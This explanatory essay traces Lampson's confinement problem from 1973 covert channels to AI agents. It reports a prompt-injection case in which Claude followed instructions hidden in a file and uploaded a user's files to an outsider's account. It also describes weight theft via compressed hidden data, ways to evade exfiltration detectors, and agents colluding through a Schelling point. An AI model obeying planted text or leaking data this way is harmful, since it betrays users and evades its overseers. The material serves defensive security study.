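# The confinement problem and AI agents: keeping a program's information in, and protecting a program from the machine that runs it

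## What is the confinement problem, and how did Lampson propose to solve it?

The confinement problem in computer security is how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller, the person or program that started it. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which lists seven ways a program could leak its caller's data and proposes rules for stopping them. Researchers who study hidden communication between programs still start from that paper, and the problem has become practical again with AI systems that can both read private files and reach the internet.

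A program is a list of instructions, and a process is a program that is running. Most computers run many processes at once, and the operating system divides the machine among them. Its trusted core, which Lampson calls the supervisor and programmers now call the kernel, decides which process runs next, how much memory each process gets and which files it may open. Anything that several processes use, such as the processor, the memory or a disk, is a shared resource. Engineers measure information in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and n bits can identify one of 2ⁿ possibilities, so ten bits can identify one of 1,024.

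Lampson (2014), in *Oral history interview with Butler Lampson*, described earlier work on several time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at the same time. A customer could run a stranger's program on private data while the stranger's other programs ran on the same computer. Today a user is more likely to face the confinement problem with an AI agent, which Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines as software that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The software sends a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) the user's request and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It runs the tools named in the model's output, sends back the results, and repeats this until the task is done. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach.

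Confinement keeps the information that a program handles from getting out. The reverse problem is to protect a program from its host, the hardware and software that run it, because whoever controls the host may be able to read or change the program's memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, is about the reverse problem, particularly machine operators who could read or tamper with an agent's data. Lampson noticed a closely related problem, that a proprietary service with private data of its own needs protection from the customer who calls it, but he set it aside and wrote only about confinement.

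### Customer, service and owner

Lampson's setting has three parties. A customer has confidential data and wants some work done on it. A service is the program that does the work, and the customer has no reason to trust it. The service's owner wrote or supplies it, charges for its use, and may want the data. For example, a customer might give a year's income and expenses to a tax program written by a stranger. The program needs the figures to compute the tax, so the customer can't protect them by denying it access.

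In 1973, Lampson considered ordinary access control, which stops a program from opening files without permission, well enough understood. A cautious customer would use it to give the service only the items it needed. Even when access control works perfectly, the service may still do its job badly, or do it well and leak the customer's input to the service's owner.

Lampson saw no general technical cure for a program that does its work badly, short of certifying the program. But a wrong answer gives the customer evidence for a claim against the program's owner, while a leak generally leaves no sign. If a program calculates a customer's tax correctly but also leaks the figures, the customer doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Jonathan Millen, who studied such leaks for much of his long career at the MITRE Corporation, made the same point in an interview with the Machine Intelligence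 Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He added that victims are reluctant to admit such thefts, and that governments often classify a known attack more highly than the information it compromised. His only evidence of real attacks before 1999 was a workshop remark by Robert Morris, a chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, that there had been some. Morris would not elaborate. We can therefore infer little from the lack of public reports about how often such leaks happened.

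Lampson wanted to confine any program without the customer having to read or understand its code. The guarantee has to hold even if the owner wrote the program to steal data. A program that works unconfined may fail when confined if it tries to leak data. The surroundings impose confinement while the program runs, so the same program can run confined for one customer and unconfined for another.

The military had met a version of the problem earlier. In MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), Schell, a retired US Air Force colonel who helped found the National Computer Security Center, recalled that designers of military computers already knew it as "multilevel security", which meant keeping highly classified data from escaping when people without clearance use the same machine. Schell said Lampson contributed a name and a bit of a taxonomy. He is right that the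 military came first, but he undersells the taxonomy, which included leaks that can occur even when all of a system's file permissions are correct.

### The seven leaks

Lampson numbered the leaks he described from 0 to 6. In each one, the service sends the information, and its owner or a program belonging to the owner receives it.

0. The service keeps the data in its own memory after the call ends, and hands it over when the owner next calls.
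1. The service writes the data into a permanent file in the owner's directory, where the owner can collect it at leisure.
2. The service creates a temporary file, as many programs must, and gives the owner access to it. The owner checks at intervals whether the file exists, and reads it before the service finishes and the file disappears.
3. The service sends a message to one of the owner's processes, using the system's normal facility for messages between processes.
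4. The service encodes the data in the bill, of which the owner must get a copy.
5. The service opens and closes files that it has permission only to read, and the owner's program detects which of them are in use.
6. The service varies the load it puts on the machine, and the owner's program measures how fast the machine is running.

Leaks 0 to 3 use facilities more or less as their designers intended, and a careful operating system can block them. The bill is harder to block because the owner is entitled to it. If the service may charge any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, each bill can carry 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The owner and the service need a code, and the simplest is to charge one dollar more than the number being sent. A tax program that processes an income of $700,000 can report it, in thousands, with a bill for $701, which looks like an ordinary price to the customer.

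Longer secrets take more calls. Three bills carry 30 bits, enough for any nine-digit number, because 2³⁰ is a little over a billion. To send the account number 123,456,789, the service writes it in base 1,024, where its digits are 117, 755 and 277, and charges $118, $756 and $278 for three calls on the same data. If the service cannot remember earlier calls, it needs an outside cue, such as the date, to pick the right digit. In general, a bill with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. Lampson judged that a suitable restriction on the form of bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A list of four permitted prices, for example, leaves 2 bits per call. He also noted a variant in which the owner pays for the computing resources the service uses. The service can then leak information to the owner through the amount of time it uses, and the remedy is to make the customer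 pay for the resources.

Leak 5 uses the interlocks that, on some systems, prevent anyone from opening a file for writing while someone else has it open for reading, and vice versa. Suppose the service has permission to read a file that the service's owner has permission to write. The service can send one bit by either opening the file or leaving it closed. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. If the attempt fails, the bit is on. If it succeeds, the bit is off, and the program closes the file again at once.

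One switch is not enough for a stream of bits, so Lampson's example uses three files, called data, sendclock and receiveclock. The data file holds the bit. The service opens sendclock to signal that a bit is ready, and the owner's program opens receiveclock to signal that it has read the bit. The table traces the bits 1 and 0, starting with all three files closed. The last three columns show each file's state at the end of the step.

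| Step | Who acts | What happens | data | sendclock | receiveclock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service | Opens data, to send a 1, and then opens sendclock | open | open | closed |
| 2 | Owner's program | Fails to open sendclock, so a bit is ready; fails to open data, so records 1; opens receiveclock | open | open | open |
| 3 | Service | Fails to open receiveclock, so the bit has arrived; closes sendclock | open | closed | open |
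| 4 | Owner's program | Finds sendclock free; closes receiveclock | open | closed | closed |
| 5 | Service | Finds receiveclock free; closes data, to send a 0, and opens sendclock | closed | open | closed |
| 6 | Owner's program | Fails to open sendclock; succeeds in opening data, so records 0 and closes it; opens receiveclock | closed | open | open |
| 7 | Service | Fails to open receiveclock; closes sendclock | closed | closed | open |
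| 8 | Owner's program | Finds sendclock free; closes receiveclock | closed | closed | closed |
| 9 | Service | Finds receiveclock free, and can start on a third bit | closed | closed | closed |

The service never writes anything. The owner's program needs sendclock to distinguish two 1s in a row from a single long 1, and receiveclock keeps the service from changing the data file's state before the owner's program has looked at it. Because each side waits for the other, the exchange works at any speed and neither has to measure time.

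Channels of this family still work. Shen, Zhang and Qu (2022), in *MES-Attacks*, built several on current versions of Windows and Linux. On Linux, the sender locks a shared file for a fixed period to send a 1 and leaves it unlocked to send a 0, while the receiver repeatedly requests the lock and times the wait. Their fastest channels sent thousands of bits per second, even out of a sandbox, with an error rate below 1%. They call Lampson's example flawed because parties who share a readable and writable file could pass the data through it directly. The objection overlooks that the service in Lampson's example can read the file but not write to it. The owner can send data to the service through the file's contents, which is harmless, but the service leaks data to the owner through the lock.

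For leak 6, the service needs no file. It can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, or change its paging rate, which is how often it makes the supervisor move blocks of memory to and from the disk. Another process running at the same time notices its own work going faster or slower. Other users' programs add noise to this channel, but the service can compensate by repeating each bit. If one reading in ten is wrong and the receiver takes the majority of three repetitions, the error rate falls to 2.8 percent. With five repetitions, it falls below 1 percent. Lampson claimed that if the service has any effect on the system, however small, some code will get the information through reliably, though perhaps at a very low rate. He credited both the file-lock leak and the system-load leak to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

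### Three classes of channel

Lampson sorted these leaks into three classes. A storage channel is anything the supervisor stores that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Examples are the service's memory, permanent and temporary files, messages between processes, and file locks. A legitimate channel is an output the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, with extra information hidden in it. A covert channel is a path that nobody intended to carry information. Lampson's example is the service's effect on the system load.

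File locks are storage channels even though the service stores nothing in the ordinary sense. The supervisor has to record whether a file is open, and the service can set that one bit of storage and the owner can test it. Lampson thought storage channels were fairly straightforward to close once someone had found them. For the file lock, the supervisor can make a private copy of the file whenever someone asks to write a file that a confined program is reading. The confined program continues reading the copy, and the writer proceeds without any sign that there was a reader. The owner's program in the table would then find sendclock free every time it tried to open that file, so it would never get the signal that a bit was ready and would record nothing. The difficulty is identifying every kind of storage that the supervisor keeps, and Lampson did not discuss storage channels beyond that point.

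Later writers classified channels differently. *The Confinement Problem*, a 2013 review by Crowell, Ng and colleagues of the forty years after Lampson's paper, describes how Kemmerer divided channels into overt and covert ones. Overt channels use objects meant to hold data, such as files and buffers, while covert channels use anything else whose state a program can observe. On that definition, a file lock is a covert channel. Much of the later literature therefore uses the phrase "covert storage channels", which would make no sense in Lampson's vocabulary.

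### The rules and what they cost

Lampson first requires a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it must not keep information within itself from one call to the next. This requirement closes leak 0, and most systems of the time could easily enforce it. In the programming language ALGOL, for instance, a procedure is memoryless if it has no variables that outlive a call and refers to no variables outside itself. As a result, the customer cannot have a service that remembers returning clients or improves with use.

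For a program without memory, one further rule, total isolation, would be enough: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." Lampson uses "call" for any transfer of control that the confined program causes, including every request to the supervisor. A program that obeys this rule cannot write a file, send a message or open a file to signal that it is busy. He considered the rule quite impractical, and losing files is only part of the reason. Control also passes to the supervisor when a program waits for the disk or its turn on the processor runs out, whether or not the program asked for anything, and leak 6 works through these implicit calls. To obey the rule, a program would need the machine to itself from start to finish. Crowell and colleagues read the rule as forbidding a program even to output a result. That reading is too strict, because Lampson's definition of the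 problem lets the program return results to its caller, but allowing this makes the rule hardly more usable.

The transitivity rule relaxes total isolation by letting a confined program call other programs, provided that each one is either trusted or also confined. If the tax program calls someone else's untrusted routine for currency conversion, the routine runs under the same constraints and can't leak the data on the tax program's behalf. The drawback is that untrusted helpers must be confined even if they need a network or a permanent file to do their work. The supervisor can't be confined because it does the confining, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

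Even a supervisor with no malicious code can leak information. In leaks 5 and 6, it does so just by doing its job, when it refuses to open a busy file or gives the processor to whichever process is next in line. Lampson concluded that a trustworthy supervisor must guard against every possible leak, and he argues in the rest of his paper that somebody could write one.

Lampson's central rule is masking, which requires that the caller determine everything a confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. In the billing example, the customer, not the service, fills in the amount. Lampson admitted that this looks absurd at first, and compared it to a purchase order. A vendor publishes its prices, the buyer works out the total and sends an order for it, and the vendor can accept or decline. A trusted intermediary could calculate the total automatically from a published formula.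 If the formula gives $40 for a return of this length, the bill is $40 whatever the income was, so the service can no longer use the amount to leak the 10 bits. Crowell and colleagues restate the rule with "distinguish" in place of Lampson's "determine". The difference matters because recognizing a bill as a possible channel does not stop anyone from using it.

A masked bill can still disclose information. If the published price rises with the number of pages, the bill discloses the number of pages. But the customer can see from the price list what the bill will disclose, and can decide whether to go ahead. The service's right to decline the order can also leak information, a problem Lampson does not discuss. If the service may decline after it has read the data, and the owner finds out whether it declined, the refusal discloses one bit. To prevent this, the service would have to accept or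 decline based on the order alone, before it sees anything confidential.

For masking to work, the customer must also be able to work out the bill. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considers a service whose billing routine sits inside an old proprietary program that nobody can certify, share or afford to rewrite. The customer can check only that a bill looks plausible. Masking is therefore unavailable unless the customer gives up the service, and the only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, which is the channel's capacity (the most it can carry per message) multiplied by the number of messages sent.

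Covert channels need one more rule, enforcement, because a customer cannot set a program's paging rate directly, as they can fill in a bill. The supervisor must make the program's use of covert channels match what the customer has specified. Suppose the tax program takes between 0.4 and 1.9 seconds, depending on the return, and the customer specifies 2 seconds of processor time and 100 disk references for every run. The supervisor slows the program down and adds spurious disk references until every run looks the same from outside. Lampson thought this conceptually straightforward but conceded that it might be expensive. The customer now pays as much for every run as for the slowest, including for disk references that do nothing. According to Crowell and colleagues' summary of a later analysis by Steven Lipner, closing channels based on time would require giving each process a virtual clock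 that depended only on its own activity. This is hard to arrange when processes share a machine and their users can look at a clock on the wall.

For customers unwilling to accept the overhead of full enforcement, Lampson proposed a less demanding option, allowing some leakage but limiting the capacity of the covert channels. The supervisor might add random delays or round every running time up to a whole minute, so that any information leaks slowly. This guarantee is weaker, and its value depends on how much harm a few leaked bits can do.

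### How far the argument holds

Lampson presented this as a plausibility argument. He reasoned that a supervisor can leak through a surprisingly large but finite number of channels, and that whoever writes it must list and block every one to make it trustworthy. His examples cover every kind of channel he had been able to think of, and his rules block each example, so he concluded that a trustworthy supervisor is possible.

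The weak step in Lampson's argument is his list of channels, as he pointed out himself. He wrote that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, then treated his own examples as a sufficient list for his argument. He therefore showed that his rules confine a program only on the condition that the list is complete. The only reason he gave to believe it is complete was that he had not thought of any other channels.

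Lampson's three classes of channel are broader than his examples. Any path that nobody intended for information counts as a covert channel, and masking applies to all covert channels, known and unknown. This correctly states what confinement requires, but it does not help the author of a supervisor. The supervisor has to make the program's visible behavior conform to a specification, and nobody can write that specification without knowing which aspects of the behavior are visible. For example, a supervisor that evens out processor time and disk references does not mask a third effect that its author never considered.

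There turned out to be many such effects. Shen and colleagues list channels that other researchers have built from processor caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data), branch predictors (circuits that guess which instruction comes next) and the buses that connect a computer's parts. A sender can load certain data into a cache, and a receiver can detect this by timing its own access to memory. Lampson's definition of a storage channel covers storage that the supervisor maintains, but the processor maintains its caches itself, at a level below the supervisor. Crowell and colleagues describe a device called the Keyboard JitterBug, which records what a person types and leaks it by slightly varying when keystrokes reach the computer. Someone who watches the timing of the computer's network traffic can recover the text. A list of the supervisor's own channels would include neither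 the keyboard nor the network.

Methods for finding channels improved. Kemmerer proposed listing every shared resource in a system and every operation that can read or change it, so that an analyst can look for pairs of operations that form a channel. According to Crowell and colleagues, this gives better assurance than the earlier ad hoc searches but doesn't guarantee that the search is complete. They judged in 2013 that confinement was far from solved, especially for covert channels. Millen concluded more generally that the whole system beneath a secure interface, including the hardware, is a potential source of vulnerability.

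Lampson's rules have held up better than his list of channels as new ones have been discovered. A newly discovered cache channel, for example, gives the supervisor one more thing to even out but doesn't change the masking rule. The later channels do make it harder to get from the rules to a working system, because a customer who has applied the rules to every known channel still cannot tell whether the program is confined. Some researchers responded by trying to prove that a mathematical model of the system has no leaks, but they must then establish whether the model includes everything a real observer can see.

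### An agent, its user and an outsider

Lampson's three parties have counterparts when the program is an AI agent. The user is the customer, who hands over files, messages or passwords because the task requires them. The agent is the service. An outsider who wants the data takes the place of the owner. The operating system, the sandbox and any network filter together act as the supervisor.

Unlike Lampson's owner, who wrote the service and could build the leak into it, the outsider need not have written any part of the agent. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining the code that agents run on Linux computers, describes the usual route, prompt injection. Someone plants text in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent's language model follows it as an instruction. The agent can then send the user's data to a stranger even if the company that built it is honest and its code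 contains no traps. The planted text can even specify what to send and where, so the outsider and the agent need no prearranged code for passing the data. Lampson's approach suits this situation because it confines arbitrary programs, whether or not the people who wrote them meant well.

The company that supplies the model is closer to a literal owner. If the model runs on the company's machines, normal use of the service sends the user's data there, and no sandbox on the user's computer can prevent it. The company is then also the model's host, so what it can read or change is part of the reverse problem of protecting a program from the machine that runs it.

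Several of the rules fit agents badly. Lampson's confined program has no memory, while developers increasingly give agents notes and stored preferences that persist between sessions. Transitivity would require every tool an agent calls to be trusted or confined. *Sandlock* observes that a single legitimate step of an agent's work often needs private data, material from outside and a connection to the outside world, so cutting off any of the three may stop the work.

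Masking is the part of Lampson's proposal that works least well for AI agents. An agent's legitimate channels are the emails it sends, the pages it requests and the code it publishes, and each can carry far more than 10 bits. To mask them, the user would have to determine their contents, which is the work the user wanted the agent to do. Schroeder de Witt adds that trained programs generally have no complete specification, so a customer cannot calculate the proper output in advance and compare. A user who approves each message before it goes out can see only that it looks plausible, like the customer checking the bill.

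Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case that involves all three parties. Anthropic makes the language model Claude, and its product Claude Cowork runs an agent on a user's computer with access to a folder the user has chosen. The sandbox let the agent contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs in order to function. An outsider's file in the folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the outsider's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter let the files through because their destination was on the approved list. This is Lampson's leak 4 with whole documents instead of a few bits, since the data left through an output that the system had to permit. Anthropic notes that after such a leak the log contains only a successful,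 authorized request, and Lampson feared leaks more than wrong answers for the same reason. Anthropic then added a filter that passes a request to its address only if the request carries the session's own credential. The agent can no longer choose the account, much as masking would require, but it still chooses the contents of its permitted requests.

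## How much can leak through a covert channel, and does limiting the leak limit the harm?

For customers who would not pay for full enforcement, Lampson suggested limiting how fast the covert channels could leak. Whether that is safe depends on how fast a channel can carry information and how little information would hurt the customer. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, precisely measures that speed. Shannon deliberately left out what the information means, so a customer cannot use his theory alone to determine how much damage a given number of bits will do.

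### Noise and capacity

Covert channels are usually noisy, because other people's programs affect the machine too and the receiver misreads some of the bits. The simplest mathematical model of this is the binary symmetric channel. Each use of the channel carries one bit, and noise flips that bit with a fixed probability p. The capacity, in bits per use, is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

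H(p) is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of an event with probability p, which here is noise flipping a bit. If noise never flips a bit, H(p) is 0 and each use of the channel carries one full bit. If noise flips half the bits at random, H(p) is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the received bit doesn't depend on the bit sent. If noise flips every bit, the capacity is again one bit per use, since the receiver can flip them all back.

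A channel with a 40 percent error rate can still leak useful information. H(0.4) is 0.529 + 0.442, or 0.971, which leaves a capacity of 0.029 bits per use. A program that can use the channel 1,000 times a second can therefore send 29 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about nine seconds. Shannon proved that a suitable code can approach the capacity with as few errors as the sender likes, and that no code can exceed it. Repeating each bit and taking a majority vote falls well short of this limit. With a 10 percent error rate, sending each bit three times delivers a third of a bit per use and still leaves some errors, while the capacity is 0.53 bits per use.

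Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, applied Shannon's theory to a computer with several users. In his example, the machine stores a single bit, which any user can read and whose value each user's only command flips. One user tries to signal to another by flipping the bit or leaving it alone, while the others flip it for their own reasons. If the receiver knows what the others did, the receiver learns one bit from each look. If not, the others' flips act as noise, and Millen derived a capacity of 1 − H(q), where q is the probability that the others flipped the bit an even number of times.

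That capacity is zero only when odd and even are exactly equally likely. An error rate of 49 percent still leaves about 0.0003 bits per use, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 15 minutes at 1,000 uses a second. Near an error rate of one half, the capacity shrinks with the square of the remaining bias, so a defender can reduce it greatly by adding noise. Millen also pointed out that the capacity depends on what the other users do, so two analysts who assume different behavior can get very different figures for the same machine.

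Proctor and Neumann (1992) concluded in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* that noise delays a compromise but doesn't prevent it. They imagined a very slow channel that answers a yes-or-no question about every 17 minutes and is wrong a quarter of the time. A spy who keeps asking the same question and accepts the more frequent answer can be 99 percent sure of it after about five hours.

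### Searching for channels

An analyst can measure a channel only after finding it. The best-known way to search is Kemmerer's shared resource matrix. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains the procedure. Each operation that programs can request from the supervisor gets a row, and each attribute of a shared resource gets a column. An R in a cell means that the operation reveals something about the attribute, and an M means that it modifies it. A small matrix for a file system might look like this:

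| Operation | File's contents | Whether the file is open | Free disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for reading | | R, M | |
| Open for writing | | R, M | |
| Read | R | | |
| Write | M | | R, M |
| Delete | M | R | M |

The analyst next looks for indirect reading. Suppose an operation reveals one attribute, and the supervisor sets that attribute according to a second one. The operation then also reveals something about the second attribute, so the analyst adds an R for it. Any column that then contains both letters is a candidate. In this matrix, ordinary file permissions govern the contents column. The middle column is Lampson's file lock. The last column is a channel Lampson did not list. One program can fill the disk or leave some space free, and another can tell which by whether it can write to the disk.

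The analyst discards candidate channels where the two programs are allowed to communicate anyway, where the sender and receiver are the same program, or where the receiver would learn nothing useful. For each remaining candidate, the analyst must work out a sequence of operations that would carry a message before counting it as a channel.

The matrix is only as complete as the system description it is built from. The guide compares a matrix built from the reference manuals for Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix, its security-hardened relative. The manuals left out about half of the relevant operations for one attribute and a third for another. Automated tools that trace how values in a program influence one another flag too many flows. On SCOMP, a secure operating system from Honeywell, one such tool flagged 68 suspicious flows, of which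 14 were covert channels. On a 20-line program, another flagged 117, and all but one were false. Careful analysis of Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years.

### Official limits and measured rates

The US Defense Department first published its criteria for evaluating computer security, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. A short section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gave three rates of leakage. Channels faster than 100 bits a second counted as "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that rate and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak information that fast. Channels slower than 1 bit a second were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, systems were supposed to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators could detect and respond to serious leaks.

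Proctor and Neumann describe the limit of 1 bit a second as a design requirement for the higher security classes. The guideline is less strict than that, and states that removing every faster channel may reduce performance too much. Proctor and Neumann thought even a required limit was too lenient. They doubted that many security officers cared whether an enemy got a secret quickly or slowly, and they recommended giving each level of secrecy its own processor so that programs at different levels would share less.

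In its guide to estimating a channel's speed, the National Computer Security Center told evaluators to assume that the sender and receiver had the machine to themselves. Other programs could slow a channel by as much as 75 percent, but they might not be running at the right moment. On this assumption, the Center estimated that channels through processor scheduling, which J. C. Huskamp had studied in 1978, could carry between 5 and 300 bits a second on fast workstations of the early 1990s. From timings on an IBM PS/2 running Secure Xenix, it calculated 48 bits a second for a channel through the system's table of files in use, and half a bit a second for one through directories. Some defenses slowed the machine only slightly. Randomly blurring the clocks that programs could see, for example, slowed a VAX by 5 or 6 percent.

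Shared hardware has since become much faster, and so have its covert channels. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, measured a channel between two separate programs running on the same Nvidia GPU. It carried 20 million bits a second on the V100 and 44 million on the newer H100, and the rate rose with each generation of chip. The H100's rate is 440,000 times the rate classed as high in the Orange Book. This trend suggests that faster chips will tend to leak faster unless their designers treat the leaks as a fault.

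Putting the programs on different GPUs helps a great deal but does not close the channel. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a channel between two GPUs connected only through their server's memory. At 50 bits a second, 0.5 percent of the bits arrived wrong, and at 100 bits a second about 9 percent did. If the errors behave like those of a binary symmetric channel, the capacity is about 48 bits a second at the slower setting and 56 at the faster one, so a sender with a good error-correcting code could send more information at the faster setting despite the extra errors.

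These experiments use two cooperating programs, so an attacker must already have code at both ends. They also move data only from one program to another on the same machine. The receiving program still needs a way to send the data out, and if that way is slower, it limits the overall rate of the leak.

### What a leak of a given speed can carry

The same rate can be harmless for one secret and disastrous for another. The table shows how long each of four secrets takes to send at four rates. The page of text is 3,000 uncompressed characters, and the weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

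| Rate | Yes-or-no fact | 256-bit key | Page of text | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits a second | 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 3 days | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit a second | 1 second | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 250,000 years |
| 20 bits a second | under a second | 13 seconds | 20 minutes | 13,000 years |
| 44 million bits a second | under a second | under a second | under a second | 2 days |

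A limit of 1 bit a second therefore protects the weights for longer than anyone could want them, but protects the key for only a few minutes. The 1993 guide uses two examples to show why a single limit can't fit every system. In the first, a computer holds up to 10,000 classified satellite images, each of about 2 million bits. Even a channel of 10,000 bits a second would take more than three minutes to leak one image, so in an hour a spy would get less than 0.2 percent of the collection and run a high risk of detection. In the second, a computer generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second, the lowest rate at which the Orange Book called for records, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second for that machine, which is fifty times stricter.

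### Limiting what leaves, to protect model weights

Model weights are among the secrets that a limit on leakage protects best, and AI companies have started to use such limits. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, so the companies guard them closely, but the servers that answer customers need both the weights and a connection to the outside. An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave those servers. Because text is much smaller than the weights, a cap can leave room for all of the customers' answers and still make copying the weights slow. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth around its weights.

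The cap has to be loose enough for real traffic, and a thief can hide data inside that traffic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modeled a thief who controls a server and some customer accounts, and who smuggles the weights out in the answers to those accounts. The time needed, in days, is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits the server sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the company has a fixed chance p of noticing the thief each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds 37 percent of the time. If the thief first shrinks the weights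 to a sixteenth of their size, it takes about six days and succeeds 94 percent of the time.

Brown and colleagues demonstrated such compression on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it to 1.15 bits per parameter and briefly retrained it, and its accuracy on a standard exam fell by only 1.6 percent. They call this sixteenfold compression, although from the usual 16 bits per parameter it is closer to fourteenfold. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can repair the model afterward. Brown and colleagues suggest that large models might shrink a hundredfold or more, but they extrapolated this from how closely compressed weights match the originals and did not test such a model on any task. The constant daily chance of detection is also a simplification, because a thief who takes more each day is presumably easier to notice.

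A company can also check the answers for hidden data. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the server picks one using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A second, trusted server with the same prompt and seed should pick the same tokens, while a server that is hiding data in its choices will sometimes pick different ones. But servers that aren't hiding data also occasionally pick different tokens, because tiny rounding differences can change the result when the choice is close.

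Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated which disagreements rounding can explain and treated the rest as suspect. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that a thief avoiding detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel's capacity. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as one in a hundred in one place and one in ten thousand in another, a large difference for a company that serves millions of answers. The method also detects only leaks that the server introduces. If the model itself has learned to reveal secrets in its answers, the trusted server will produce the same answers, and the check won't detect the leak.

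Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 detector by setting it to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed every stream of answers from a thief who did not know the seed, and raised false alarms on every honest stream from the same four models. The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this tested only one possible way to use the detector. Their own detector keeps a running score across answers. Each answer that contains an unusually large disagreement raises the score, each answer without one can lower it, and an alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. This method provably keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and software stay like those used to calibrate the detector.

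The detector always caught a thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. A thief who knew the seed could be more careful. On one model the detector caught such a thief at 0.026 bits per token, but on another it missed one leaking 0.030 bits per token through all 250 of the test's answers. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 260 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400, or roughly 30 answers of the length in the experiment. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such slow leaks may be tolerable for weights but not for small secrets.

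A thief might also want a model's abilities without its weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, Claude Haiku, sent a larger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. The answers total ten bits, compared with thousands for a full response. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

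Most of that gain did not come from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19 percent on one set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered, and 67 percent compared with 72 on a set of only twelve number theory problems. On one competition test, Haiku did better alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can transfer an ability, but it is a good illustration of the general principle that a receiver who already knows most of what the sender knows can get by with a very short message.

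### One damaging fact

In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt used this principle to argue that limiting how many bits leak may not limit the harm at all. Schroeder de Witt accepts that a channel's capacity limits how much can leak, but disputes the assumption that a small leak does little damage.

Suppose a clinic gives an AI agent a patient's medical record of a million bits, and the clinic's engineers guarantee that at most one bit can reach an insurer. The insurer would learn almost nothing from an arbitrary bit of the record. Now suppose the insurer has an agent too, and both agents can reason about what the other will expect. They both know which question an insurer would most like answered, perhaps whether the patient has a certain diagnosis. The clinic's agent can then send the answer in one bit, without agreeing on the question in advance or using any of the channel's capacity to state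 it. The insurer learns the most damaging fact in the record even though the engineers' guarantee holds.

The agents in this example rely on what economists call a Schelling point, a choice that stands out so clearly that people make it without consulting each other. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city, for example, may both go to the main railway station. Schroeder de Witt calls the resulting difficulty the strategic confinement problem. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the agents are compressing the data, with their common knowledge as the codebook, but stresses that they choose to keep the part that does the most harm.

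According to Schroeder de Witt, a security argument may still go from a small leak to a small harm if it establishes at least one of three conditions:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to leak according to the consequences.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most damaging fact.

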